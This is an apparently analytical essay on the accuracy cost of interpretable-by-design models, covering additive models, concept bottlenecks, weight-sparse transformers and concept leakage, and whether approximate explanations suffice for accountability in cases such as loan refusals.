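A network that is explainable by design avoids the proxy problem because people read the network itself. But it may be less accurate than an ordinary network, or need more computing power to reach the same accuracy. The size of the difference depends on the kind of data and on how much of the computation has to be readable.

### Additive models for tabular data

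Readable models come closest to opaque ones on tabular data, which has a row for each case and a column for each variable. The strongest readable models for such data include generalised additive models, the sums of curves that Rudin counts as simple. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, gives the formula for a version that also covers pairs of variables:

g(y) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

- y is the prediction, and g converts it to a scale on which the scores add up.
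- β₀ is a constant.
- fᵢ is the curve for variable i, which a person can draw as a line on a graph.
- fᵢⱼ is a surface for two variables together, which a person can draw as a contour map. The model can leave out pairs that don't matter.

One widely used method, the explainable boosting machine, builds these curves and surfaces from many small decision trees. Each tree corrects a little of the error that the earlier ones left.

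Pairs matter when the effect of one variable depends on another. Suppose a city's bike rentals average as follows (the figures are invented).

| | Working day | Weekend |
|---|---|---|
| 8 am | 300 | 50 |
| 2 pm | 100 | 350 |

A model with one score for the hour and one for the type of day has to predict the same difference between 8 am and 2 pm on both types of day. If all four combinations are equally common, the predictions with the smallest squared error are 175 at 8 am and 225 at 2 pm on both types of day, and each is wrong by 125. Adding a score for each combination of hour and type of day removes the error.

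On real rental records, Koike found that an explainable boosting machine with only a curve for each variable had a typical (root-mean-square) error of 99.8 rentals an hour. Adding surfaces for pairs of variables reduced the error to 49.4.

### Comparisons on tabular data

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning methods on 20 data sets. After 68,500 runs, they found "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability for tabular data. This is evidence against the idea that only opaque models can be accurate. Additive models could still be less accurate on average, because a tradeoff that appears on most data sets but not all is not strict.

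A systematic review, *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, found that neither consistently outperformed the other. Neural networks tended to do better on data sets that were larger or had more variables, although this advantage narrowed over time. Additive models were competitive on smaller data sets. Dziugaite and colleagues' analysis would predict this pattern, because restricting the set of models helps most when data are scarce.

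Billa et al. compared 16 readable methods with one another on 216 data sets. In regression, where a model predicts a number, explainable boosting machines ranked first, followed by a group that included symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data. In classification, explainable boosting machines had a slight lead, but the results of most other methods were hard to tell apart. Semenova, Rudin and Parr suggest treating similar results from different methods as an indirect sign of a large Rashomon set, so the classification results give some support to looking for readable classifiers.

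Symbolic regression did very well on small data sets but compared less well with other methods as the number of cases grew, and extra training time did not help. Billa et al. suspect that its strong bias toward short formulas keeps it from capturing finer patterns in large data sets. If so, keeping the formulas readable sacrifices more accuracy as the data set grows.

Some readable models also take much longer to train. One algorithm that searches for the best small decision tree took about 100 times as long as the usual rule-of-thumb method, but its trees were considerably smaller and almost as accurate.

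None of these 16 methods is an opaque network or a large collection of trees, so the study cannot show how far readable models lag behind the best opaque ones. A public leaderboard called TabArena can. *TabAbax* (2026) gives the standings of October 2026, which cover 99 entries and 51 data sets. The table below uses two of TabArena's measures:

- Elo ratings work as they do in chess. A method with a lead of 400 points should beat its rival on about 10 data sets out of 11.
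- Improvability is the percentage by which a method's error would fall if it matched the best method on each data set. Lower is better.

| Method | Readable | Elo, classification | Elo, regression | Improvability, classification | Improvability, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Yes | 1,070 | 435 | 32.1% | 38.7% |
| Explainable boosting machine | Yes | 1,302 | 1,150 | 22.1% | 16.4% |
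| LightGBM | No | 1,416 | 1,515 | 19.3% | 10.6% |
| Kumo-Tabular | No | 1,920 | 2,395 | 5.7% | 0.7% |

LightGBM adds up the predictions of many decision trees. Kumo-Tabular is a tabular foundation model, a neural network already trained on a vast number of other tables. It takes the rows with known answers as part of its input and predicts the answers for the remaining rows without further training.

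By these ratings, LightGBM should beat the explainable boosting machine on about 66 per cent of classification data sets and 89 per cent of regression ones, but not by much. On a data set with these average figures, LightGBM's error would be about 3 per cent lower in classification and 6 or 7 per cent lower in regression.

Kumo-Tabular should win almost every time, with about a sixth less error in both classification and regression. Its Elo lead is twice as large in regression because it wins more consistently there, not because it wins by a larger margin. TabArena scores classifiers on the quality of their predicted probabilities, so a sixth less error does not mean a sixth fewer wrong answers.

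This larger gap is recent. *TabArena* (2025) ranked LightGBM third in its first standings. By October 2026 LightGBM was 25th, and most of the models above it were tabular foundation models. Kruschel and colleagues made their comparison before these networks existed, so their conclusion was reasonable at the time. Readable models roughly match the opaque methods of a few years ago but trail the best current ones.

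### Whether additive models are readable enough

Koike argues that explainable boosting machines are less readable than their reputation suggests. Their contour maps can be so irregular, with sharp local jumps, that an expert cannot check them against what is known about the subject. Koike's alternative, BAM, allows each pair of variables only one smooth hill or valley, which can be steeper on one side than another. Training determines which pairs the model uses.

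With 15 hills and valleys, BAM's error on the bike rentals was 66.0, much lower than that of an explainable boosting machine with curves alone but 34 per cent higher than that of one with surfaces as well. Compared with that second version, BAM's error was also 27 per cent higher for California house prices and 8 per cent higher for wine ratings. The difference was very small in three classification tasks, where BAM was slightly better in one and slightly worse in two.

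The TabArena figures may therefore understate how much accuracy readable models lose in regression. They also come from combinations of several tuned models. A single tuned explainable boosting machine, which would be easier to read, had an overall rating of 1,220, compared with 1,254 for the combination.

### Prototype networks for images

A curve for each pixel would be a poor explanation, because a single pixel means little to a person. The survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) notes that interpretability is defined differently for such raw data, and that people may need a visual explanation. Designers of explainable image networks therefore usually keep the ordinary layers and make only the last steps readable.

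Rudin's example of a network that compares birds with prototypes comes from *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019). The network's convolutional layers turn a photograph into a grid of cells, each holding a list of numbers that describes one patch of the picture. Each prototype is a list of the same length. The network compares it with every patch, and only the highest similarity counts towards the scores.

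During training, the network repeatedly replaces each prototype with the closest patch from a real training photograph. People can then judge whether the patch resembles the new bird.

On photographs of 200 bird species, Chen and colleagues' networks were at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks with the same convolutional layers. Adding up the scores of several prototype networks raised the accuracy but left several times as many prototypes to read. The 2021 survey cites this work among designs that "do not sacrifice accuracy but gain substantial interpretability". That slightly overstates the result, because there was a small loss of accuracy.

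### Concept bottlenecks for images

A concept bottleneck forces a prediction to pass through named human concepts. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) introduced the modern version in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. Madsen and colleagues summarise the design as:

x → c → y

Here x is the input, c is a list of scores for the concepts, and y is the prediction. For a bird, the concepts might include the colour of its wings and the shape of its beak. Each training example must be labelled with the right concepts as well as the right answer. The training loss has separate terms for errors in the concepts and in the prediction. If the last step is a weighted sum, a reader can see how much each concept contributed. A person can also correct a concept the network got wrong and see how the prediction changes.

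Koh and colleagues' standard network misclassified about 17.5 per cent of the bird photographs. Their bottleneck network misclassified about 20 per cent when they trained both steps together, and about 24 per cent when they trained the steps separately. In a second task, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, the bottleneck network was no less accurate than the standard one. Radiologists grade knees by features such as joint narrowing, so the concepts probably covered most of the information needed for grading.

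A bottleneck loses accuracy when its concepts leave out something useful. Suppose two equally common species of gull have the same value for every named concept. If the network passes on only a yes or no for each concept, the last step has to give both species the same answer and will be wrong for half of these gulls. Rules over discrete activations have the same limit on accuracy. Developers can raise the limit by adding more concepts or a residual channel for whatever the concepts miss.

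Newer image networks that learn rules during training, such as the one with class-specific sparse filters, also lose little or no accuracy. But in all these designs, people can understand only the final part of the computation.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to make a language model's whole computation readable. They trained transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each table of weights and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each unit then has few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many units.

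To measure readability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two possible next tokens. In one, it has to close quoted text with either a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performs well and counted its connections. They switched off everything outside the circuit by fixing each unit at its average activation.

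These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. Switching off only a task's circuit severely damaged performance on that task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient for the tasks.

The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later in the text, an attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the mark the model uses to close the text.

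A second circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list would dilute this average. When they tested the full model on long nested lists, it wrongly closed them with one bracket. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. The explanation predicted mistakes on inputs that nobody had used to find the circuit, which is strong evidence for it.

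For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but raised the loss. Making the model larger while keeping the number of non-zero weights the same made the circuits smaller and lowered the loss. Larger sparse models can therefore be more capable and more readable, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, for both training and use, as ordinary models of comparable capability.

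The figure of 16 has to be read in light of the far greater computation the sparse model needs to match the ordinary one's loss. Gao and colleagues expect better training methods to reduce the penalty, but they think weight-sparse networks are unlikely ever to be as efficient as ordinary ones, and so unlikely to reach the capabilities of the most advanced models.

The circuits are also not always easy to read. The team chose three that looked simple, and each still took about a day of a researcher's time. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several units. Some units carried information in how strongly they were active, so describing them as on or off would omit some of it.

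Gao and colleagues suggest two uses for the method despite its drawbacks. Researchers could build readable models up to about the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and look for similar circuits in more advanced models. They could also train a sparse model alongside an existing one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's.

In an early test of these bridges, the team changed the unit that represents the type of quotation mark in the sparse model, then used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. The sparse model used this way is a proxy for the ordinary one, so researchers would again have to check whether the two models work alike.

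### Steerling-8B

Madsen and colleagues constrain much less of the network. Their Steerling-8B does most of its computation in an ordinary transformer, with a concept module between the transformer and the final step that scores each possible token.

The module needs labelled concepts, but no suitable collection existed at the scale of a language model's training text, so Madsen and colleagues built one, called Atlas. They extracted hundreds of millions of descriptive tags from millions of documents and merged them into more than 33,000 concepts. They then trained a separate model to label passages with these concepts and used it to annotate more than a trillion tokens.

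For each token, the transformer produces a list of numbers, h. The concept module expresses this list as a sum, which in simplified form is:

h = Σ cᵢeᵢ + r

In h = Σ cᵢeᵢ + r, cᵢ is the strength of concept i, eᵢ is the vector that represents it, and r is the residual. The final step takes the dot product of h with each possible token's fixed weights, w, so the token's score is Σ cᵢ(eᵢ · w) + r · w. A user can strengthen or suppress concept i by changing cᵢ.

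Madsen and colleagues trained language models with and without the concept module, over a roughly 1,000-fold range of computing power. They did this both for models that predict text from left to right and for models that fill in masked tokens, as Steerling-8B does. In both kinds, the module reduced accuracy slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale.

The results for these smaller models predicted Steerling-8B's loss to within 0.11. That is a good prediction over such a range of sizes, but a difference of 0.11 changes the typical probability of the right token by about a tenth. The fit therefore cannot rule out a small extra drop in accuracy at the larger size.

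Madsen and colleagues also compared Steerling-8B with open models of similar size whose developers had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Its average benchmark performance was within about 10 per cent of theirs, so if they averaged 60, it would average about 54 or more. This comparison is weaker evidence about the concept module than the controlled one, because the models also differ in their training data and design. Part of the gap may be due to the difference in computing power.

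### The Standard Interpretable Model

Barbiero and colleagues report no loss of accuracy for language models that follow their Standard Interpretable Model, which requires that concepts have shared meanings, that the output depend only on those concepts, and that the concepts be combined in simple ways. A training penalty encourages a model to meet these requirements on familiar inputs, while building them into the architecture guarantees them on every input, including out-of-distribution ones.

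By their definition, a concept has the same meaning for a model and a person if the two scores for it move in the same direction. If someone enlarges the apple in a picture, for example, a model that uses the concept "size" should give it a higher score for size. The two scores don't have to be equal, because the scale is arbitrary.

Barbiero and colleagues use a residual channel to keep their models accurate, and they propose two conditions for it. Isolation shields the readable part of the model from the residual, and consistency preserves the interpretable properties in the whole model.

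### How much passes through the residual channel

A residual channel makes good accuracy much easier to achieve, so accuracy alone is not evidence that the concepts contribute to the predictions. In the extreme case, the residual could contain a complete opaque model, and the system would be as accurate as that model even if the concepts contributed nothing.

It therefore matters how much of each prediction passes through the residual. Madsen and colleagues found that models with more computing power relied more on the concepts and less on the residual. This is encouraging, because the models could instead have improved by relying more on the residual, which nobody can read.

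But a small residual can still determine the output. Suppose a language model is completing "They spent the weekend in", and its top two candidates have these invented scores.

| | "Paris" | "Lyon" |
|---|---|---|
| Concept: France | 3 | 3 |
| Concept: cities | 2 | 2 |
| Residual | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 5 |

The concepts account for five of the six points for "Paris", or 83 per cent. But they contribute equally to both cities' scores, so only the residual puts "Paris" ahead. A reader who saw only the contributions to "Paris" would learn why the model chose a French city but not why it chose Paris. To explain the choice, developers would have to report how much of the difference between the leading candidates comes from the residual, as well as the residual's share of the winning score.

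Weight-sparse transformers have no residual channel in this sense, because all their connections are sparse. People have traced only a few of their circuits, and everything else in them remains unexplained.

### Why the results for language models differ

These three projects seem to disagree about whether a readable language model has to be less capable, mostly because they try to make different amounts of the model readable.

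| | Weight-sparse transformers | Steerling-8B | Standard Interpretable Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part that people should be able to read | The whole computation | The step from concepts to output, and links to the input and training data | The concepts and how they determine the output |
| What counts as readable | Small circuits for simple tasks | Accurate concepts that match their labels and carry most of the prediction | Meeting the three requirements |
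| Residual channel | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reported cost | 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power | Small, and the same at every scale | None |

Steerling-8B's concept module contains only 4 per cent of the model's parameters. The explanation can show that the concept "French" raised a word's score, but not how the transformer detected that the text was about France. Gao and colleagues want to explain that earlier computation too, and their constraint affects every weight in the model, so it is not surprising that their approach reduces accuracy more.

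The results are therefore compatible, and together they suggest that making the last step of a language model readable sacrifices little performance, while making all of it readable still sacrifices a great deal. The image networks fit this pattern, since they lose only a few points of accuracy but leave their convolutional layers unexplained. The evidence would be stronger if researchers applied the same measures to all these models, for example by counting the connections in Steerling-8B's circuits.

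### Whether concept labels only make a model look readable

Another objection applies to any model that learns from concept labels. Training rewards scores that match the labels, so a good match shows that training worked, but not that the model uses the concepts as a person would. Madsen and colleagues report several improvements with scale, including more accurate prediction of concepts and a closer match between concepts and their labels. These two are close to what the training aimed for, so they are weaker evidence of readability than a test that played no part in training.

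A model can match the concept labels by detecting something that often appears with the concept instead of the concept itself. If most birds with webbed feet in the training photographs are on water, a network could learn to detect water and still score well on "webbed feet". Its explanation for classifying a bird as a duck would look sensible but be wrong, because the network would have detected water rather than webbed feet. Concept scores can also contain information that their names don't suggest, a problem known as concept leakage.

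Steerling-8B has an additional source of error because another model supplied most of its labels. If that model labels every passage that mentions a dose in milligrams as "medicine", Steerling-8B may learn to do the same. Its concept scores would then match the labels on a recipe for a vitamin drink, even though a person would not label the recipe "medicine".

The exact arithmetic of the concept module does not answer this objection, because it gives the contribution of a concept called "medicine" to a score whether or not the name is right. Changing the concept's strength is more informative. If suppressing it makes the model write less about medicine without affecting what it writes about other subjects, the name is probably about right.

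Barbiero and colleagues' definition of shared meaning suggests another test, changing the input. If someone edits the webbed feet out of the duck photograph but keeps the water, the score for "webbed feet" should fall. If the score stays the same, the network has learned a different concept from the one on the label.

Gao and colleagues avoid part of the problem because their models learn without concept labels. Researchers name the units afterwards and check the names by changing activations, but a name can still fit only the examples they looked at. When the team examined the quotation-mark circuit on the full range of training text, only some of its units had the same meaning throughout.

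## What else a constrained architecture can lose

A network built to be readable can be as accurate as an opaque one and still be worse in ways that accuracy does not measure. Its explanations may not reflect how it makes its predictions, which defeats the purpose of the constraint. It may also fail to learn patterns that nobody has named yet, so people can learn less from it.

### How a concept score leaks

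Unreliable reasons are a known problem in concept bottleneck networks. The score for a concept such as "has wings" is usually a number between 0 and 1, and concept leakage occurs when the exact number carries information about the answer beyond the concept itself.

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, by Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, describes a network that must tell cats from dogs using only the concepts "fur" and "tail". Both animals have fur and a tail, so the concepts should be useless. But the network can still tell them apart if it gives the two animals slightly different scores, and its last step subtracts "tail" from "fur", multiplies by 100 (an invented figure) and applies the usual S-shaped curve.

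| Photograph | Fur | Tail | 100 × (fur − tail) | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.96 | 0.94 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Dog | 0.94 | 0.96 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Dog, after a user sets "fur" to 1 | 1 | 0.96 | 4 | 0.98 |
| Either, after a user sets both to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

The network classifies both animals correctly, and its concept scores look excellent. Yet anyone who read the weights would conclude that a tail is strong evidence against a cat. The third row shows a worse problem, where the network changes its prediction from dog to cat after a user correctly confirms that the dog has fur.

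Training both steps together rewards this trick. If the network scored both concepts at 0.95 for both animals, the last step could do no better than chance. Moving the scores to 0.96 and 0.94 raises the concept loss (the sum of −log p) by about 0.0001 per photograph but lowers the loss on the answer from 0.69 to 0.13.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines leakage about the answer as:

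I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

Here C is the true label for a concept, Ĉ is the network's score for it, and Y is the answer. I(A; B) is the mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. If cats and dogs are equally common, the true label for "fur" gives 0 bits about the animal, while the score gives 1 bit because it identifies the animal. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) also counts leakage between concepts, where one concept's score gives more information about a second concept than the first concept's true label does.

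### Experiments that found leakage

The same problem can occur without joint training. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to score handwritten digits on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They then fixed that network and trained a second one to predict from the two scores whether a digit was odd or even. None of the digits was a 4 or a 5, so the true concept labels were always "no", and a network given only those labels would have been right half the time. The second network was right 69 per cent of the time.

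A score for "is a 4" depends on how far a digit is from the boundary between 4s and everything else. Different digits lie at different distances, so the score gives some information about which digit it is, even when the answer is always "no".

Mahinpei and colleagues then replaced the concepts with meaningless ones. Each was defined by a random dividing line through the space of possible images, with "yes" on one side and "no" on the other. The task was again to tell odd digits from even ones.

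| Number of random concepts | Accuracy from yes-or-no labels | Accuracy from continuous scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A network that classified the images directly reached 99 per cent accuracy. So a bottleneck network can use meaningless concepts and still be fairly close in accuracy to an opaque one, which makes good accuracy poor evidence that the concepts matter to the task.

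Leakage can also make up for a missing concept. In another experiment, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent quantities were positive, but the bottleneck had units for only two of them. The answer depends on the third quantity whenever those two disagree, so predictions from their true labels alone can be at most 75 per cent accurate. The jointly trained network exceeded 90 per cent because its two scores also carried information about the third quantity. Even with all three concepts in the bottleneck, the scores carried information about one another's concepts, and the last step's weights made one concept look more important than it was.

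*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by shuffling concepts. Shuffling destroys the concepts' meaning, so a model that relies on that meaning should do no better than chance, which is 10 per cent for photographs of ten kinds of object. One design avoids labelling concepts by hand by taking its concept scores from a general network that matches images to text. It leaked strongly because its last step predicted the answer from the continuous scores. The paper's proposed model showed no sign of leakage.

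### Forcing the scores to 0 or 1

In the cat and dog example, rounding every score to 0 or 1 removes the difference between 0.96 and 0.94, so the last step receives only whether each concept was judged present. Similarly, Havasi and colleagues draw a yes or no for each concept, using its score as the probability of a yes, and average the predictions from 200 such draws. They also train the last step on the true concept labels, so it cannot learn a code hidden in the scores.

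They compared this with continuous scores on photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 concepts. In the table, λ is the weight joint training puts on predicting the concepts correctly.

| Bottleneck | All 112 concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous scores, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Continuous scores, λ = 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Yes or no | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Yes or no, predicted in sequence | 81.4% | 81.7% |

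The network in the first row got all 112 concepts right only 0.1 per cent of the time but still identified most of the birds. If errors were independent, that rate would imply about 94 per cent accuracy on each concept, so a user checking one concept at a time might see little wrong.

The network in the third row loses accuracy with yes-or-no concepts partly because it predicts each one separately. It may therefore assign both "fur" and "scales" to the same animal, although no animal in the data has both. The version in the last row predicts the concepts one after another, using the earlier predictions to make the later ones. This nearly eliminates the accuracy gap, but training takes about five times as long as with continuous scores. The comparison slightly favors the yes-or-no networks because their last step was a small neural network, while the continuous ones used a weighted sum, which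 is easier to read.

Networks with yes-or-no concept values also became more accurate as users corrected more concepts by hand, whereas the jointly trained networks with continuous values quickly got worse.

These networks had every concept they needed. When the list of concepts is incomplete, using yes-or-no values removes the leaked information that was making up for the missing concepts, and accuracy drops to what is possible with the named concepts alone. In the example with three quantities, it drops from over 90 per cent to at most 75.

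Rounding also does not rule out leakage altogether. If the last step learns from the network's own yes-or-no predictions, the network could pass on the answer by marking every dog as having no tail, although this would be an obvious error in the concept. With enough concepts, even accurate labels can describe the input in ways their names do not suggest. Mahinpei and colleagues' 100 random yes-or-no labels were meaningless, but they were enough for 78 per cent accuracy.

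### The defence of leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers have been too quick to treat leakage as a fault. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, and a network that uses only those concepts will be too inaccurate for anyone to adopt. The alternative is "benign" leakage, where the network must keep whatever information about the answer the concepts lack, but separate from the part of each concept's representation that a user changes when making a correction.

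The proposed method adds a term to the training loss that measures the error on the answer after every concept has been set to its true value. The last step then has to learn to use correct concepts together with whatever else the network supplies.

Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on the birds with only 22 concepts. One network had 500 extra unnamed units, and another had a bottleneck designed to leak very little. The network with the extra units identified 73.3 per cent of the birds and the other 47.6 per cent, though their concept scores were similar. Correcting concepts still improved the leaky network, and it weighted the concepts much as the other did. On average, the two networks shared 4.3 of the five units they weighted most heavily for each species, about as many as two low-leakage networks trained from different random starts. Without the extra training term, they shared only 2.0.

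This is good evidence that a leaky network can respond sensibly to corrections, but weaker evidence that the concepts explain its predictions. The difference in accuracy means that the leaky network was right on at least a quarter of the photographs where the other network was wrong, and the 22 concepts are unlikely to fully explain those predictions. Five large weights can also have less effect than 500 small ones combined.

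Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a network without leakage cannot explain those birds either, because it misclassifies them. That is fair, and a partial explanation of a correct answer is often useful. But users need to know that it is partial. This is a reason to put the extra information in separate units, where developers can measure how much it contributes, rather than leave it hidden in the score for "fur".

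### Whether a constrained search misses new knowledge

The other possible loss is new knowledge. Townsend and colleagues list discovering concepts "previously unknown to domain experts" among the reasons for explaining networks. They suggest that a constrained search might make such discoveries harder, but they do not test this.

How plausible such a loss is depends on what the constraint restricts. A concept bottleneck restricts the vocabulary, which Barbiero and colleagues make explicit by assuming a user with a fixed vocabulary. A chess program limited to "material", "king safety" and "pawn structure" has no unit for a strategic idea that no player has had. Such an idea could enter the program's calculations only by leaking into the scores for those three concepts or through a residual channel.

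Other designs restrict the form of the calculation, so they can capture a new pattern only if it fits that form. An additive model can learn a curve that nobody expected, but it will miss a pattern that depends on three variables together. Weight-sparse transformers learn without concept labels, so their units can represent things people have never named.

### What AlphaZero taught grandmasters

The best evidence that unconstrained networks contain new knowledge comes from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing itself, without any human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that strong human players lacked.

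1. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred in a position with weaker lines it had considered. They then looked for a weighted sum of a few activations that was consistently higher along the preferred line, and treated it as a candidate concept.
2. They collected positions in which the candidate was especially strong and used them to train an earlier version of AlphaZero. They kept the candidate only if this helped the earlier version find the right moves in new positions of the same kind.
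3. They checked whether patterns of activation from AlphaZero's own games described the candidate better than patterns from human games did. If not, they discarded it as something people probably knew already.
4. They gave grandmasters puzzles based on the remaining concepts, let them study AlphaZero's solutions, and then tested them on new puzzles.

Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) report that all four grandmasters in the study, each a current or former world champion, did better after studying the solutions. They call the study preliminary and the result a proof of concept, which is about right. Some of the improvement could have come from practice with unusual puzzles, and four players are too few to tell.

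If the result holds up, it confirms part of Townsend and colleagues' argument, because a network trained without regard to explanation learned something the best human players could still use. The result does not show that a constrained program would have missed the same concepts, since nobody trained one for comparison.

A study of another chess network suggests why restricting a network to a human vocabulary might hinder it. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examines a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but in deeper layers accuracy fell to 50–65 per cent. The deeper layers may hold better concepts than ours, or they may just have dropped information that was no longer needed to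 choose a move, and the accuracy figures are consistent with both explanations.

### Learning a pattern and getting it out

A pattern inside a network adds nothing to human knowledge until someone extracts and understands it. Suppose an opaque network learns 40 patterns that are new to experts, and researchers can extract and understand 5 per cent of them. A readable network learns only 10 such patterns, but researchers can understand half. The opaque network then leads to two discoveries and the readable one to five. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they illustrate how a network can learn more new patterns and still lead to fewer discoveries.

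Schut and colleagues needed a purpose-built method to find candidate concepts in AlphaZero, and they discarded any that they could not teach to another network. Any knowledge contained in the discarded concepts is still in AlphaZero.

Gambhir and colleagues argue for a stricter standard in physics, where a result counts as a scientific discovery only if people can follow how the model reached it and relate it to what they already know. Otherwise nobody can check it or say what is new about it. On this view, an opaque network can contribute to a discovery but can't make one by itself. Physicists could still usefully train one without constraints to find out whether a pattern exists, then look for a readable model that captures it.

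### Patterns that readable models exposed

Readable models have proved useful, especially for revealing patterns that nobody should act on. In the best-known case, a neural network trained in the 1990s rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. The researchers noticed the problem because they had also fitted a set of rules to the same hospital records, and one of the rules was that asthma lowers the risk of death. They could have deleted that rule, but the network might have learned other patterns of this kind that nobody could see, so they decided not to use it on patients.

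In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues returned to the pneumonia problem with an additive model that included pairs of variables. It was about as accurate as a random forest, and its curves again showed asthma lowering the risk. The curves also showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably because they too got care sooner. A doctor could see each of these effects on a graph, and the team could remove one without retraining the rest of the model.

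Someone could have found the asthma effect in the neural network by changing "asthma" from yes to no and watching the prediction, but only if they had thought to check that variable. An additive model shows every variable's effect, including those that nobody suspected. Similarly, in Rudin's work on New York's electrical grid, readable results helped the team find errors in the data.

These cases are modest discoveries. Doctors already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so they recognised the pattern as misleading. They learned how past treatment had shaped the records. AlphaZero's concepts were new to experts in the field, which makes them closer to what Townsend and colleagues had in mind. Yet a hospital may well gain more from finding out that its data are misleading than from a new concept that is hard to teach.

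### Leaving room for unnamed concepts

Some researchers try to get both benefits by adding unnamed units. Havasi and colleagues gave their bird network up to 100 additional yes-or-no concepts, whose meanings were learned in training. When they withheld some of the known concepts, the extra ones made up the lost accuracy, and it still helped when users corrected the named concepts. If a person can work out what a new unit represents, they can name it and add it to the list.

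The same paper has a measure of how much the list is missing:

completeness = I(Y; C) / I(Y; C, X)

Y is the answer, C is the set of named concepts, and X is the input. In the example with three quantities and two concepts, the answer contains 1 bit of information. The two concepts determine the answer half the time and otherwise give no information about it, so they supply 0.5 bits and the completeness is 0.5. A low value shows that there is something left to find, but not what it is.

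Leakage can similarly be a sign of missing knowledge. Mahinpei and colleagues point out that if continuous scores predict the answer much better than yes-or-no labels do, the concepts may need replacing or dividing more finely, and experts can look at the scores for ideas.

Turning the clue into a concept is harder. Mahinpei and colleagues also gave a network a spare unit for the missing third quantity, but the unit did not reliably learn it and sometimes carried information about the two named concepts instead. Havasi and colleagues accept that their extra units may be impossible to interpret, and leave how to present them to people for later work. The residual in Steerling-8B raises the same problem on a much larger scale.

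No study seems to have directly compared discovery under constrained and unconstrained training. Chess would be a good place for such a comparison. Researchers could train three programs to the same playing strength: one unconstrained, one limited to human concepts and one with sparse weights. They could then filter the concepts from each program as Schut and colleagues did, and teach each program's concepts to a different group of strong players. Another group would study ordinary puzzles for the same number of hours.

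## Whether an approximate explanation is enough for accountability

A researcher can discard an explanation that turns out to be wrong. A wrong explanation is harder to undo when someone has to answer for a decision, because other people act on it. For example, if a bank's neural network refuses a loan, three people might want to know why.

- A loan officer who has to justify the refusal needs the network's actual reason for refusing this applicant, and evidence that the reason is a good one.
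- An applicant who wants to contest the refusal needs to know which facts counted against her, so that she can correct a mistake or argue that a fact should not count.
- An auditor looking for errors needs leads to follow up.

An approximate explanation is often enough for the auditor, who can test whatever it suggests on the network itself. LIME exposed a fault in a classifier by highlighting "Posting", even though its explanation left out nearly everything else. But an approximate explanation that contains nothing suspicious does not show that the network is free of faults, since a fault may lie in the part it omits. The loan officer and the applicant, however, need an explanation that is true of one particular decision.

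### A surrogate for 1,000 loan decisions

Suppose a bank's network decides 1,000 applications, and the bank explains the decisions with a short list of rules that has 92 per cent fidelity. In 80 cases the rules lead to the opposite decision from the network's, so they cannot explain what it decided.

Refused applicants are the most likely to ask for reasons, but the overall fidelity score does not show how well the rules match the network's refusals.

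| Contradictions among the 300 refusals | Contradictions among the 700 approvals | Fidelity on refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 100% |
| 24 | 56 | 92% |
| 50 | 30 | 83% |
| 80 | 0 | 73% |

The bank can at least find these 80 cases by comparing the two outputs. In the other 920, the reasons may still differ. Suppose the rules refuse anyone who earns less than £25,000. An applicant earns £22,000, but the network refused her because of a recent missed payment and would have done so at any income. If the bank tells her that her income was too low, she may wait for a pay rise, reapply and be refused again.

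The bank can test the stated reason by raising the income in her record and running the network again. If the result is still a refusal, low income was not decisive on its own. It could still have been a genuine reason, because some applicants have two problems that are each enough for a refusal, so correcting only one changes nothing. To check for this, the bank would have to change each fact separately and then both together.

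Suppose the bank runs this test in the table's third case, where the rules match 250 of the 300 refusals, and finds that the stated reason makes a difference in 200 of them. Only two thirds of the people it refused then have a stated reason that passed the test, even though the rules have 92 per cent fidelity.

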